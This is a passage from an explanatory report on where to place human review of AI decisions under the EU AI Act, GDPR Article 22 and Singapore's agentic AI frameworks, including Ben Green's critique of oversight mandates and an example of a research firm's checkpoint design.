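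The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and stop using it if they have reason to think using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. They can decide how to organize the work, but only to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the provider's instructions require a recruiter to review every rejection before the applicant hears of it, they effectively determine where the review happens. A deployer should therefore read the instructions before designing a checkpoint.

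*Article 12*, as reproduced on the independent website artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace what happened and spot risks. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Only logs for remote biometric identification must identify the people who verified a result, so a hiring system's log could meet the specific requirements of Article 12 without naming any reviewers.

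*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It proposes also recording checkpoints, transfers of authority, corrections and who owned the final decision. These are worth recording, but Article 12 doesn't list them. Janssen argues more cautiously that Article 14 is the better basis, because an organization needs a record of the relevant facts to show that oversight was possible.

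Basic logging takes fairly little time to set up. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that did it in about 32 person-hours over two working days. The company's logs show which customer organization used the AI, but not which person, and adding names could conflict with data privacy, according to the paper. The research firm would face the same problem, since a log of how quickly each analyst works is personal information. The firm could limit who sees individual results and use them first for training.

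The European Commission is due to issue guidelines on these requirements, which may add detail. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Solely automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Being refused a loan would normally count as such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

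An organization can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, which creates a temptation to add a reviewer who changes nothing. European data protection authorities addressed this in their 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making, which require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who confirms 300 rejections in an hour has 12 seconds for each, too little time to consider much of that data.

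In 2023, the EU Court of Justice made the rules on automated decisions harder to avoid. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. The legally relevant decision may therefore come one step before the one a person signs. If an AI ranks 300 job applicants and a recruiter carefully reads only the top 20, nobody has considered the other 280, and the ranking has arguably already decided their applications.

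Article 22 doesn't name a step for review either, but unless an exception applies, a person must be able to change the decision before it affects anyone. That rule could change under proposed GDPR amendments, which were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from the European digital rights group EDRi, objects to a proposal to stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions.

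### Singapore's two frameworks

Singapore's guidance covers where to place human review in more detail than either EU law. Besides the irreversible and unusual actions described earlier, IMDA recommends human approval before an agent edits sensitive data or makes a final decision in a field such as healthcare or law. It also suggests letting users set their own limits, for example on the size of a purchase. If the reviewer is unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default. For high-risk actions, the system can require the reviewer to write a reason before approving or rejecting, which would also make the event log more useful than if it recorded only a click.

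One of its case studies covers X0PA, a recruitment software company that keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. The shortlisting checkpoint deals with the 280 unread applicants better than a check at the end could, provided the recruiter looks at some of the people the AI ranked low.

None of this is compulsory. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, describes the framework as a best-practice guide.

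The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's banks, published a separate framework for agents in finance in July 2026, called SAFR. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), it places governance checkpoints between each decision an agent makes and its execution. Software verifies and records each action at these checkpoints because agents in finance can act too fast to wait for a person every time, as the checkpoints discussed so far would require. Pan's article adds that the framework covers when to escalate an action to a person. This resembles the arrangement that suited the research firm's approval prompts. SAFR isn't binding either. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement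 of what supervisors expect.

### Ben Green's objection

A rule that requires human oversight can do harm if the oversight doesn't work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. As a result, he argued, the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. When such a system fails, they shift the blame from the agency that chose it and the company that built it to the employee who approved its output.

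*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about Article 14 but goes too far in saying there is no evidence that human oversight works. Clinicians who corrected speech-recognition notes, for example, removed most of the serious errors. Still, catch rates vary so much that nobody can assume oversight works in a particular case, which is enough to support Green's argument.

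The worry about legitimizing bad systems applies differently to the EU's AI Act and GDPR. Adding a reviewer doesn't get a company out of the AI Act's requirements. *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a reviewer can change which rules apply, so companies have a much stronger incentive to add a token reviewer.

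Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency must justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine that case. This is a better rule than only requiring a reviewer, because it makes the agency test the review before relying on it. But it would be slow and expensive for small decisions, and an agency could still test its reviewers under easier conditions than they will face at work.

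Article 26 requires reviewers to have training, authority and support, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors they catch. On automation bias, Article 14 says only that reviewers should be able to "remain aware" of it. This looks weak, since even physicians with AI training did worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong.

A good design record helps determine who is to blame when a check misses an error. At the research firm, it shows that the analyst catches about 62% of misread figures and has 20 minutes per table, and that the head of research is responsible for the checkpoint. The firm knew that about 38 of every 100 wrong tables the analyst checked would get through, and decided the check was still worth having. When one of those 38 reaches a client, the event log can show whether the analyst opened the filing. If they did, the miss is part of the risk the firm accepted, and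 the head of research should be the one to explain it to the client.
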